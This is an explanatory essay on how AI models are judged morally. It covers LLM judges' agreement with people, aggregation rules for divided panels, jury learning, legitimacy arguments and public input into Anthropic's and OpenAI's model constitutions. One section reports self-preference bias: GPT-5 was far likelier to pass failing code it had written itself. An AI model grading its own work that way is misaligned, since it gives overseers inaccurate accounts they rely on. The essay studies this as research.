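Researchers usually show that an LLM judge is accurate by comparing its verdicts with people's. The LLM is accepted as a judge because its verdicts agree with theirs, so those people are indirect judges even if they never see most of the answers in the test.

In the study by Shen and colleagues, the hidden panel consisted of Prolific workers from the United States, Canada and Britain whose first language was English. They rated 74 of the business proposals without knowing whether a single model or a team wrote each one. Both the workers and the LLM judge found the teams' proposals less ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, the workers gave the teams' proposals 0.38 and the single models' 0.72, while the LLM judge gave them 0.42 and 0.85.

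Agreement about individual proposals was weaker, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two sets of ratings (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones). Only one worker rated each proposal, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from the judge and how much from individual workers' quirks. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the workers weren't ethicists, so the check shows agreement only with lay opinion.

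Other checks vary a good deal:

- *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate which values a model's answers expressed. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.75 with those of three human annotators, who had a correlation of 0.76 with one another.
- *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared LLM judges with people on 300 samples of models' behaviour. The correlation was 0.60 for how guarded a model was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. Agreement improved when the researchers averaged each model's scores over many samples.

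The low figure for deference is a concern for moral tests, because giving in to a user who is wrong can be a moral failing. LLM judges may be fairly good at telling which of two models is better overall but poor at judging a single answer.

An LLM judge can also look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines LLM judges of software work, such as short descriptions of what code does. Researchers often measure how well the judge agrees with several people's combined rating, such as the median, and compare that with how well individual people agree with each other. This favours the machine, because a median smooths out each person's quirks. When He and colleagues also compared each person with the median of the others, the best judges from three earlier studies did worse than people overall. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and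 GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. The study of expressed values avoided this mistake by comparing GPT-4o with each annotator separately.

A model and a person may give the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models label 500 moral cases. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each matched the human majority on 88 or 89 per cent of them. In one case, somebody says they don't have to pay a toll because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three human annotators labelled it irrelevant, while all the models labelled it morally wrong. The models also mentioned promise-keeping much less often than people did when explaining what was wrong with an excuse.

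The models in that study labelled cases and did not grade other machines. But a model with the same tendencies, used as a judge, might mark down a chatbot that correctly explained why the excuse was irrelevant. The human majority also came from a small panel, with three annotators per case from a pool of five, all from a broadly Central European background, and a different five might have given different reasons.

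People also influence the result by writing the criteria that an LLM judge applies. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) asked models to write their own criteria for dilemmas from *MoReBench*, then had an LLM judge check whether these covered the points in the philosophers' rubrics. The models missed some points, but the paper attributes the gap to how the human rubrics were constructed. If that is right, some of what looked like weak moral reasoning was a difference between the models and the people who wrote the rubrics.

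### Models that favour their relatives

Makers have a conflict of interest when they grade their own machine, and something similar happens when a model grades its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on computer code, where running the program shows whether an answer is right. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to judge wrongly that it had passed when GPT-5 had written the code as when an unrelated model had. GPT-5 got 97 per cent of its verdicts right overall, but its mistakes strongly favoured its own work.

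On a medical benchmark, where many criteria are matters of opinion, self-preference bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable than those about accuracy, which is a concern for moral tests, where tone and tact matter. However, two of Meta's Llama models judged their own medical answers more harshly than other models' answers.

A model that prefers its own family's answers may be biased, or those answers may be better, so its preference should be compared with that of other judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers to general requests. With a tie counted as half a win, Qwen's judge preferred Qwen's answers 62 per cent of the time, while the other judges preferred them 54 per cent of the time. Yi's judge preferred Yi's answers 50 per cent of the time,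 which looks neutral on its own, but the other judges preferred them only 42 per cent of the time. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by about eight percentage points. Across all four families, the bonus ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Familiarity may explain part of this. On average, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to a judge in text from the judge's own family. In Awuni and colleagues' analysis, predictability statistically accounted for much of the bonus, though this doesn't prove that it caused the bonus.

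The order of the answers mattered even more. Swapping the two answers in a pair changed the judges' choice 55 per cent of the time, so a test should show every pair in both orders.

### Does a panel of models help?

One remedy is to use several models. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge, showed less favouritism and cost less than a seventh as much. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models reduced favouritism without removing it. The choice of models still matters, as Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel that balanced the four families altered 18.5 per cent of the results.

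Panels are much less helpful against mistakes that the models share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. The formula for correlated judges gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2, so the nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On a second set of sentences, the best member did better than the panel, scoring 84.2 per cent to the panel's 77.7.

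An organiser may want a panel to show how opinion divides more than to match the majority. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested how well 32 models do this on similar language tasks. If 60 per cent of people give one answer and 40 per cent another, the panel should split the same way. The models reproduced such splits about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would.

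Neither study concerned morality, and models' errors might be either more alike or less alike on moral questions. Li and colleagues also found that they could make panels of five or seven models slightly more accurate by replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different mistakes. To find such replacements for a moral test, an organiser would first have to choose people whose verdicts she could compare with the models'.

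## How should a divided panel reach one verdict?

The judges on a panel will probably disagree about the machine, whether they are affected people, ethicists or members of the public. The organiser therefore needs an aggregation rule to combine their judgments into one verdict. Until she chooses one, nobody can say how the choice of judges affects that verdict.

### Nine judges and four rules

Suppose a landlord has forty applicants for a flat and asks a chatbot how to choose. The chatbot tells him to consider only people with written references from two previous landlords. Nine judges read the conversation: three landlords, three tenants and three Roma people who have had trouble renting. Two of the tenants approve, and so do all three landlords, who say the advice treats every applicant alike. None of the Roma judges approve, because hardly anyone they know has ever had a landlord who would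 write a reference.

| Rule | What the chatbot needs | What it gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 of 9 judges | 5 | Pass |
| Two-thirds majority | 6 of 9 judges | 5 | Fail |
| Unanimity | 9 of 9 judges | 5 | Fail |
| Every group must mostly approve | 2 of 3 judges in each group | 3, 2 and 0 | Fail |

If the organiser replaces one landlord with a fourth Roma judge, who disapproves, approval falls to four and the chatbot fails under simple majority, but the verdicts under the other rules don't change. If she instead replaces a Roma judge with a fourth landlord, who approves, the chatbot passes under the two-thirds rule but still fails under unanimity and the group rule. The mixing formula gives a panel's overall approval rate, which the group rule doesn't use. Under the group rule, a single seat would give Roma people as strong a veto as 34 seats out of 100.

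Simple majority counts every judge equally and overrules as few of them as possible. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) objects that majority voting drowns out minority perspectives, often those of the most vulnerable people. This describes the Roma judges' position fairly, but landlords are also a minority, and being outvoted isn't always unjust.

A two-thirds rule favours the outcome that takes effect if the vote fails, so the same opinions can lead to different results. With five judges in favour of a chatbot and four against, the result depends on what the organiser asks. If she asks whether to release it, five votes are too few and it stays off the market. If it is already in use and she asks whether to withdraw it, four votes are too few and it stays in use.

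Requiring unanimity protects each judge from being overruled, but it makes a machine less likely to pass as the panel grows. If each judge independently has a 95 per cent chance of approving, a panel of nine will pass the machine 63 per cent of the time, and a panel of 100 less than 1 per cent of the time.

The group rule protects people who would always lose a headcount, but it also lets two landlords block a chatbot that tells tenants their rights. Somebody also has to decide what the groups are. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this kind of problem to gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw voting districts to change who wins. Suppose most groups, rather than all of them, must mostly approve. The chatbot passes because most landlords and most tenants approve. But if the organiser groups the same nine judges by age, and the numbers approving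 are three, one and one, it fails because only one group mostly approves.

### A veto in proportion to size

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to protect minorities without fixing the groups in advance. Any judges who share an objection can act together, and their power to block grows with their number. The method needs several options to compare, such as four possible answers to the landlord.

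A set of judges can block an answer if they all disapprove of it and the share of the options that they all prefer to it is greater than

1 − (their share of the panel)

The three Roma judges make up a third of the panel, so they can block an answer only if they all prefer more than two-thirds of the answers over it. If they agree on which of the four answers is worst, they can block it, because they prefer the other three, or 75 per cent, over it. They can't block the second worst, because they prefer only two answers, or 50 per cent, over it.

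Dong and colleagues compared majority rule with the proportional veto on 319 sets of four AI answers to ethical prompts, which people had ranked and could mark as unacceptable. In 50 sets, majority rule accepted at least one answer that a minority could have blocked under the veto. In 52 sets, the veto accepted an answer that fewer than half of the people approved.

They also devised a compromise that compares the number of objectors with the number of people who approve of an answer, rather than with the whole panel. By design, it never accepts an answer that has either fault. The experiment therefore measures how often the faults arise, which is in about one set in six for each, but not whether judges would prefer the compromise. The analysis also depends on everyone answering honestly. A group that knew the rule might rank a good answer last to get rid of it.

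### Why averages reward advice that offends nobody

Many tests average scores instead of counting votes. Terwiesch and Meincke did this for usefulness, and they acknowledge that their measure "penalizes controversial advice". An answer that every judge scores 5 out of 7 has an average of 5. An answer that half the judges score 7 and half score 1 has an average of 4, so it loses, although half the panel thought it could hardly be better. To draw level, it would need a 7 from two-thirds of the judges:

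7 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 5

Another measure can reverse the result. If the organiser uses the percentage of judges who give at least a 6, the divisive answer scores 50 and the inoffensive one scores 0.

Terwiesch and Meincke suggest that two pieces of advice, one worth 1 and the other worth 7, might be better than a single piece worth 5, because a person can ignore bad advice and lose little. That seems right for one of the letter writers in their study, a retired woman whose husband refuses to discuss his own retirement. She might gain a lot from an odd suggestion and can always ignore it. The argument works poorly for the landlord's chatbot, because the judges who would give its advice a 1 belong to the group that would suffer from it, and rejected applicants cannot ignore the landlord's decision.

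Averaging doesn't seem to explain why GPT-4 did as well as Appiah. If half the scores were 7 and half were 1, their standard deviation, a measure of spread, would be 3. In the Wharton study, the standard deviations were between 1.3 and 1.7, and GPT-4's were slightly larger than Appiah's in all three pools, so there is no sign that GPT-4 matched him by being blander. However, Terwiesch and Meincke suspect that training on human feedback had taught it to be agreeable, which would help any model in a test that uses averages.

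*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that evaluators disclose how much they agree and why they differ, and not force an average on items without consensus. An organiser can easily publish the spread of scores beside the average, but if somebody has to decide whether to release the machine, she will still need a rule for reaching one verdict.

### When the reasons contradict the verdict

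A panel can also contradict itself. Suppose three judges agree that a chatbot acted well if, and only if, it was honest with the user and considered everyone its advice would affect. They vote as follows:

| | Was it honest? | Did it consider everyone affected? | Did it act well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

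Each judge is consistent, but most judges believe the chatbot met the first condition for acting well, most believe it met the second, and most believe it did not act well. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the general version the discursive dilemma. The chatbot fails if the panel votes on the verdict, but passes if the panel votes on each condition and lets the verdict follow from the results.

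Majority votes on the reasons can even contradict a unanimous verdict. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these reasons, so every reason has two-to-one support, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice. In the same way, a panel that votes on each reason separately could pass a machine that every judge thinks should fail.

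One might hope to avoid this with something cleverer than majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of these demands:

- It works for every possible combination of consistent opinions.
- It treats all judges alike.
- It treats all questions alike, so that the same pattern of votes always produces the same answer.
- It always gives the panel a complete set of answers that fit together logically.

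Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes this as the first of a long list of such impossibility theorems.

An organiser therefore has to give something up. She can use the panel's answers about the reasons to determine the verdict, but judges may disagree about which questions are the reasons. For example, a judge who is certain that the chatbot acted badly might conclude that it can't have considered everyone. Alternatively, she can require a larger majority. With k questions, the panel's answers can't contradict one another if each needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the judges. For the three questions in the table, that means more than two-thirds. No answer there has the support of more than two of the three judges, so the panel would avoid the contradiction but decide nothing.

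The problem can easily arise with a rubric like those in *MoReBench*, if several judges mark each criterion and the organiser takes the majority view on each. The makers can use these results to see what to improve. But if the organiser wants to report that the panel found the machine acceptable, she should also ask the judges directly whether they find it acceptable.

### Decisions that no panel can make for itself

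The organiser has now made several moral decisions without consulting the judges. Baum argues that such decisions are unavoidable when building AI to follow society's combined ethical views, and his argument applies equally to a panel. Somebody must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A vote can't settle these questions on its own, because somebody must first decide who votes and how. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

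The way people's views are measured can change the result. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would hurry, while one that asked her how people should drive would save energy. Either method could be said to reveal her real view. The method also mattered in the Wharton study, where online workers scored GPT-4 and Appiah equally when they saw one answer at a time but preferred GPT-4 when they had to choose.

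Comparing machines in pairs can also fail to produce a winner, as Condorcet, of the jury theorem, discovered. Suppose three judges rank three chatbots:

- Judge 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Judge 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Judge 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Chatbot A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so the winner of a knockout contest would depend on which two the organiser compared first. She could ask how strongly each judge prefers one chatbot to another, but Baum points out that some people have values they refuse to give up in exchange for anything. If two judges hold opposite values of this kind, comparing the strength of their views won't help her choose.

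Baum concludes that designers who defer to society still have to make ethical decisions, and can at most impose less of their own view. That may still be very valuable, because a panel can reach a verdict that its organiser didn't want. The choice of rule matters less when judges agree. If eight of the nine judges had approved of the chatbot, it would have passed under both a simple-majority rule and a two-thirds rule.

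*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes between applying a rule, choosing it and having the authority to choose it. An organiser may be able to count votes correctly but have no right to decide what majority is enough. Whoever has that right should set the majority before the judges vote. Otherwise the organiser could look at the votes and choose a rule that gives the result she wants.

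### Jury learning

Developers of software that filters abusive comments have to settle similar disagreements. They typically pay several people to label each comment, keep the majority's label and train a model to reproduce it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the user choose whose views the software follows.

The user specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men split evenly between four ethnic groups. A model then predicts how individual people who fit the description would rate a comment, from 0 for harmless to 4 for extremely toxic. It learned from the ratings of 17,280 people, who each rated at least 20 comments. The system randomly draws 100 juries that match the description, averages the predictions within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. It labels the comment toxic if the median is 1 or more.

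The model's predictions for individual people were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.81 for a version given only people's group memberships and 0.90 for an ordinary model that predicts one rating for everybody. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, which fits the evidence that groups explain little of how strict a judge is.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of them. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the raters in the original data. On average, the juries reversed 13.6 per cent of the ordinary model's decisions, mostly on comments that divided the raters more than usual. Some of these decisions may have changed only because the jury model was better than the ordinary one, since it also predicted average ratings better when its jurors were the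 people who had rated the comments.

The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. For the nine judges and the landlord's chatbot, replacing one approving judge with one who disapproves would reverse the decision. An organiser could publish the size of this change with her verdict, so readers would know how much the verdict depended on her choice of judges.

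An explicit choice of jurors can still be unfair. Gordon and colleagues warn that a user who selects racist jurors will get racist software, and they recommend publishing each jury's make-up so that people can object to it. The jurors also never see the comments being judged, because the software predicts how they would rate them. Its average error of 0.61 is large when a single point separates a harmless comment from a slightly toxic one.

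In some newer work, language models play the jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gave models varied juror profiles and had them judge controversial criminal cases. The simulated jurors stuck to their first impressions, and their decisions reflected ideology or affinity with the defendant, much as legal psychologists have found with people. But unlike a juror in jury learning, who is based on a real person's ratings, a model playing a juror may be acting out a stereotype.

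Gordon's moderators chose panel members by race, gender and political party, but moral outlook may be a better basis for choosing them. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) cites research in which people's beliefs about fairness, responsibility and authority predicted their verdicts in court cases.

### Should the judges talk to one another?

Real jurors discuss a case before they decide, but neither of these systems simulates discussion. Discussion could change the verdict on the landlord's chatbot. If a Roma judge explained why so few of her relatives have references, one of the approving tenants might change his vote, and the chatbot would then fail by five votes to four. The count would be the same if he had only given in to avoid an argument, but then the panel would have lost an honest opinion instead of learning something.

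Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, ran an experiment that helps tell these apart. Groups of four or five people judged moral dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. The groups were more willing than individuals to accept breaking a moral rule for the greater good. But members' private judgements afterwards were less utilitarian than their group's verdicts, which suggests that members had conformed without being persuaded. People also felt less stressed after judging together, so sharing the decision may have made the harm easier to accept.

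Other experiments found a shift in the opposite direction. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, the share of utilitarian judgements was 52.9 per cent when people answered intuitively, 43.7 per cent when they deliberated alone and 37.0 per cent after group discussion. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* reports that adults chose the utilitarian option less often in groups, while adolescents changed their minds about equally in both directions. Differences in age, culture or dilemmas might explain the conflicting results, but an organiser can't use them to predict which way discussion will move her panel.

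The experiments also cannot show whether discussion improves moral judgement, because ethics has no independent check on which answers are better. Baum doubts that groups do better than individuals in general, since groups are prone to groupthink and favouritism, and many of the best moral philosophers worked largely alone. Discussion can also undermine the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires, because one persuasive judge can lead all the others into the same mistake.

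Discussion helps more clearly when judges are missing facts. If the tenant didn't know that many Roma families have no references, he can check what he has heard and vote on better information. List and Pettit suggest that discussion may also help judges who still disagree, by leading them to see their dispute as a single scale, from those most worried about discrimination to those most worried about landlords' freedom. If, on each question, the judges who say yes are all at one end of this scale, and the number of judges is odd, the majority's answers will always match those of the judge in the middle, so they can't contradict one another.

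An organiser who wants these benefits can hold secret votes before and after the discussion. If the tenant says aloud that the chatbot should fail but still approves of it in secret, the organiser knows he wasn't persuaded. The second vote is probably the best to count, because it lets judges use what they have learned without having to please the group.

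## Why should someone who disagrees accept the panel's verdict?

Suppose the nine judges discuss the landlord's chatbot, vote again in secret and pass it five to four. Mirela, one of the three Roma judges, still thinks its advice will keep families like hers out of decent flats. The organiser can show her that everybody followed the rules. She may agree and still ask why the opinion of five other people should matter to her.

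### Two kinds of reason

Schuster and Kilov think there are two good answers to a question like Mirela's. One is that the judges are probably right, which would give her an epistemic reason to accept the verdict. Airline passengers have this kind of reason to let the pilot land the plane. The other is that the judges reached the verdict by a fair procedure that was open to people like her, which would give her a political reason. Someone whose candidate loses an election has a political reason to accept the winner as mayor, even if they still think the voters made a serious mistake.

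An epistemic reason can be too weak to change Mirela's mind. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that the chatbot's advice was wrong, and thinks that panels like this one are right 60 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. After the panel approves the advice, her confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

so she should be a little less sure but still disagree. If such panels were right 90 per cent of the time, her confidence should fall to 31 per cent. In this simple model, she should change sides only if the panel's reliability is higher than her own confidence. A political reason doesn't depend on these numbers, because it doesn't ask her to change her mind at all.

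Rawls worked on both kinds of reason. He wanted the competent judges he described in 1951 to supply evidence about moral principles, which is an epistemic job. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how people can share a state when they will never agree about religion or morality. He thought free people who reason carefully and in good faith will still reach different conclusions, because the evidence is complicated, they weigh the same considerations differently, and their lives have taught them different things. His solution was an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same political arrangements for different reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks God wants faith to be voluntary, and an atheist because he doesn't want the state to impose a religion on him.

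Schuster and Kilov borrow this idea and call a moral disagreement reasonable if the outlooks behind it are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, such as tolerance and respect for individual rights. The dispute about references seems to qualify, because the landlords and Mirela both appeal to fairness. A judge who simply doesn't want Roma neighbours does not hold a reasonable view in this sense, so the organiser doesn't need to find a reason that would satisfy him.

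Schuster and Kilov write about AI systems that make decisions on a large scale, not about panels, and they think legitimacy matters because of that scale. A driver who swerves to save himself endangers whoever happens to be on the pavement, but if every self-driving car protected its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, pedestrians as a group would carry the extra risk every day. Schuster and Kilov's standard is fairly low, since either kind of reason is enough, even if someone could reject it.

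### Crowds, feedback and constitutions

They apply this standard to three ways of giving an AI system its values, and conclude that none supplies either reason on controversial questions. In all three cases, the epistemic argument rests on the lack of an independent check in ethics. The political argument needs more explanation.

A crowdsourced system such as Delphi learns from many people's judgements of particular cases. Suppose the public disagrees about whether a history of drug abuse should move a patient down the waiting list for a donor organ. In a referendum, people can read the proposal, argue about it, vote and see the count. Workers who label invented transplant cases for an AI system have no proposal to read or argue about, because the system derives its policy from their labels afterwards, and they can't tell what difference their own labels made. Schuster and Kilov therefore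 think that people who disagreed with the outcome would have a political reason to accept the referendum's result but not the system's policy, even if the entire population had done the labelling.

Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. These raters can't foresee what the chatbot will learn from their feedback. They might teach a system not to mark down job applicants for attending a women's college, but this doesn't settle whether a firm full of men should hire a woman over a more experienced man. When raters disagree, developers usually treat the disagreement as noise, so the chatbot learns the majority's preference.

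A model's constitution is a written set of principles that its developer trains it to follow, partly by having a model grade answers against them. Everyone can read the principles, which is an improvement. But suppose citizens debate and adopt three principles for a system that advises judges on criminal sentences: serve the common good, put marginalised communities first and correct historical injustices. The trained system then recommends long prison terms for minor drug offences, because it has learned to rank the common good above the other two principles. The citizens chose the principles, but they had no control over how the system would balance them and cannot fully understand how it does.

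### Does a voter need to see how it works?

This argument requires a lot of transparency. People who elect a mayor can't predict how she will settle a planning dispute in her third year, or observe her thinking when she does. They have reason to accept her decision partly because they can vote her out.

Schuster and Kilov also consider whether a method could be legitimate because everyone affected has reason to agree to it. They think crowdsourcing fails this test because someone might reasonably insist on a vote after public debate. An anarchist can object to elections too, but Schuster and Kilov reply that everyone plausibly has good reason to accept the basic structure of a democratic society, and that nobody has shown the same for crowdsourcing. This reply is fair, but it suggests a way to make crowdsourcing legitimate. If an elected parliament adopted it for organ waiting lists and could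 drop it next year, people who objected to the policy would have much the same reason to accept it as other laws they dislike.

Public input may therefore contribute to legitimacy without supplying all of it, provided that somebody accountable can correct the result. Schuster and Kilov propose something similar. They point out that people already accept controversial decisions from unelected officials. A public health officer who restricts smoking works for an institution that voters control indirectly, and she can justify the restriction by the harm of second-hand smoke, which people can contest. They think neither indirect control nor a contestable justification would be enough alone, but that the two together plausibly are, and they want AI systems to meet both conditions. The reasons a system gives would have to be the ones that actually produced its decision, not excuses composed afterwards.

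A panel is easier to defend than a training method, because Mirela had read the conversation and knew how much her vote counted. But the organiser will use the verdict to decide whether the chatbot may advise thousands of other landlords, in conversations no judge has seen. As a reason to accept the chatbot's future conduct, the panel's vote therefore shares some of the weakness of the citizens' vote on sentencing principles.

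The epistemic part of the argument is harder to answer, except where a dispute turns on facts that somebody can check.

### A thousand Americans write a constitution

AI companies have tried to provide the political reason by asking outsiders what the companies' models should value. Most of these outsiders helped write or revise a standard, so they acted as a panel that supplies the answer key. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing consensus that developers should not decide alone how language models behave. The paper grew out of a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit.

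In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic describes how about 1,000 American adults helped choose rules for a chatbot. A survey company recruited them to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They also had to say they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. The organisers added this condition because people in the pilots had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. But it also excluded anyone who had never taken an interest in AI, though such people may still be affected by it.

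The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that it considered hateful, irrelevant, duplicate or unworkable, which left 275. One of the removed statements proposed keeping AI from people with criminal records. The average participant cast 34 votes, so hardly anyone can have considered the whole list.

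Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and a statement needed enough support in both to enter the constitution. This rule protects the smaller group, but it also removes most of the controversial questions. The rejected statements included one that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare. A chatbot will still have to answer people who ask about such conflicts, so leaving both statements out doesn't keep it neutral. The public's constitution therefore gave the least guidance on the questions where Schuster and Kilov think people most need a reason to accept the outcome.

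Anthropic's staff merged similar statements and rewrote them in the form the training method required. They then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's. The two constitutions shared roughly half of their concepts and values, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. People found the two models equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, though Anthropic calls the difference small.

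The experiment had little effect on the company's products. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, about disability rights. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri complains that the much longer constitution of January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment or use its lessons. He argues that Anthropic had shown that democratic input works and then ignored it. But the experiment showed only that a company can train a model on rules the public helped to write, and that the model may be slightly less biased. It didn't show that people who disliked those rules would accept them. Abiri also calls the public's constitution "democratically formed", although company staff and their partners had chosen the participants and edited the text.

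### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. They did not read the Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained each ranking.

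A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This is encouraging for OpenAI, but the company had already trained that model on data about human preferences, so its rankings might have matched people's partly because it could predict what they like, regardless of the Spec. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

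Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company accepted a change on political content for a broad audience, but did not accept changes on political messages tailored to particular people or on erotica for adults. OpenAI had reasons that the participants may not have considered, such as the risk of mass political manipulation. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec, so the public had the least influence over the most binding rules.

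OpenAI lists several weaknesses. It never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it worried that a process with so many automated steps might not be legitimate enough. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can send comments but have no vote.

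In January 2026, the researchers also published the participants' reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests. One request was for the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for an answer without moral or religious commentary, and another called for an explanation of the Islamic context. The full dataset includes such conflicts, but a shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per request and, according to Hitzig and colleagues, often reflects the dominant views. They add that other people, requests or ways of combining the answers would have given different results.

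Publishing the reasons gives people who disagree no vote, but it does let them find and correct a factual mistake behind a verdict.

### Clergy, philosophers and 81,000 users

In 2026 Anthropic mostly consulted experts and religious thinkers. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) reports that the company asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback on the constitution, which it calls the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. For future versions, Anthropic expects to consult more experts in fields such as law, theology and psychology. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) says the company has since met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

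Personal contacts played a part in who attended. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes a meeting in late March with around 15 religious thinkers. Greg Cootsona, who runs an organisation that advises technology companies on AI ethics, was invited by e-mail. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic had asked for names. A meeting in April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants. Someone whom nobody recommended had no way to get an invitation, though this may be a sensible way to find thoughtful people.

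The best-documented result is an experiment inspired by scholars of character formation, who had talked about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. The company reports markedly less misbehaviour in several internal tests, but it doesn't yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause. Asking experts for ideas that can be tested is a good use of them, but it doesn't give anyone a political reason to accept Claude's values.

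It is less clear what happened to the rest of the advice. Green told Scientific American that the people in his meeting listened with great interest but weren't sure what to do with the advice. He believes the company is sincere. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, suggests looking at what such companies do and at their business incentives instead of trying to judge their sincerity. That seems the better test for someone who disagrees with the outcome, since sincere people can listen carefully to an objection and still ignore it.

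At Anthropic's request, the rabbi Mois Navon published a Jewish critique of the constitution (Navon 2026, in *Claude's Constitution*). Nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI for a study listed in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, but this was not a vote on Claude's values. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and security, questions whether outside examiners will ever have real authority to amend the constitution. So far the company decides and publishes the result, but Abiri argues that telling people about a decision does not give the company their authority to make it.

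A company could reply that this is normal, since a restaurant doesn't hold a vote on its menu and people who dislike it can eat elsewhere. That defence works fairly well for a chatbot's tone of voice, but not for Mirela, because the landlord chose the chatbot and she can't avoid the consequences by choosing another.

### Choosing by lot

An organiser can choose judges by lot instead of relying on contacts or paid volunteers. Ancient Athens filled its juries this way, and many modern courts begin jury selection by drawing names at random. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a public question and make recommendations, usually start by inviting thousands of people at random. They then draw members from those who accept, so that the assembly matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region.

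A lottery makes it hard for the organiser to pack the panel with people who agree with her. It also gives everyone the same chance of a seat, at least if everyone invited accepts. In a town of 100,000 people, a panel of 100 gives each resident a one in 1,000 chance of having a hundredth of the say. On average, that is one part in 100,000, the same share each resident would have if the whole town voted.

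But 99,900 residents have no say. They may trust a panel of people like themselves, and they can't complain that anyone chose to leave them out. That gives them some political reason to accept the verdict, but a weaker one than if they had voted.

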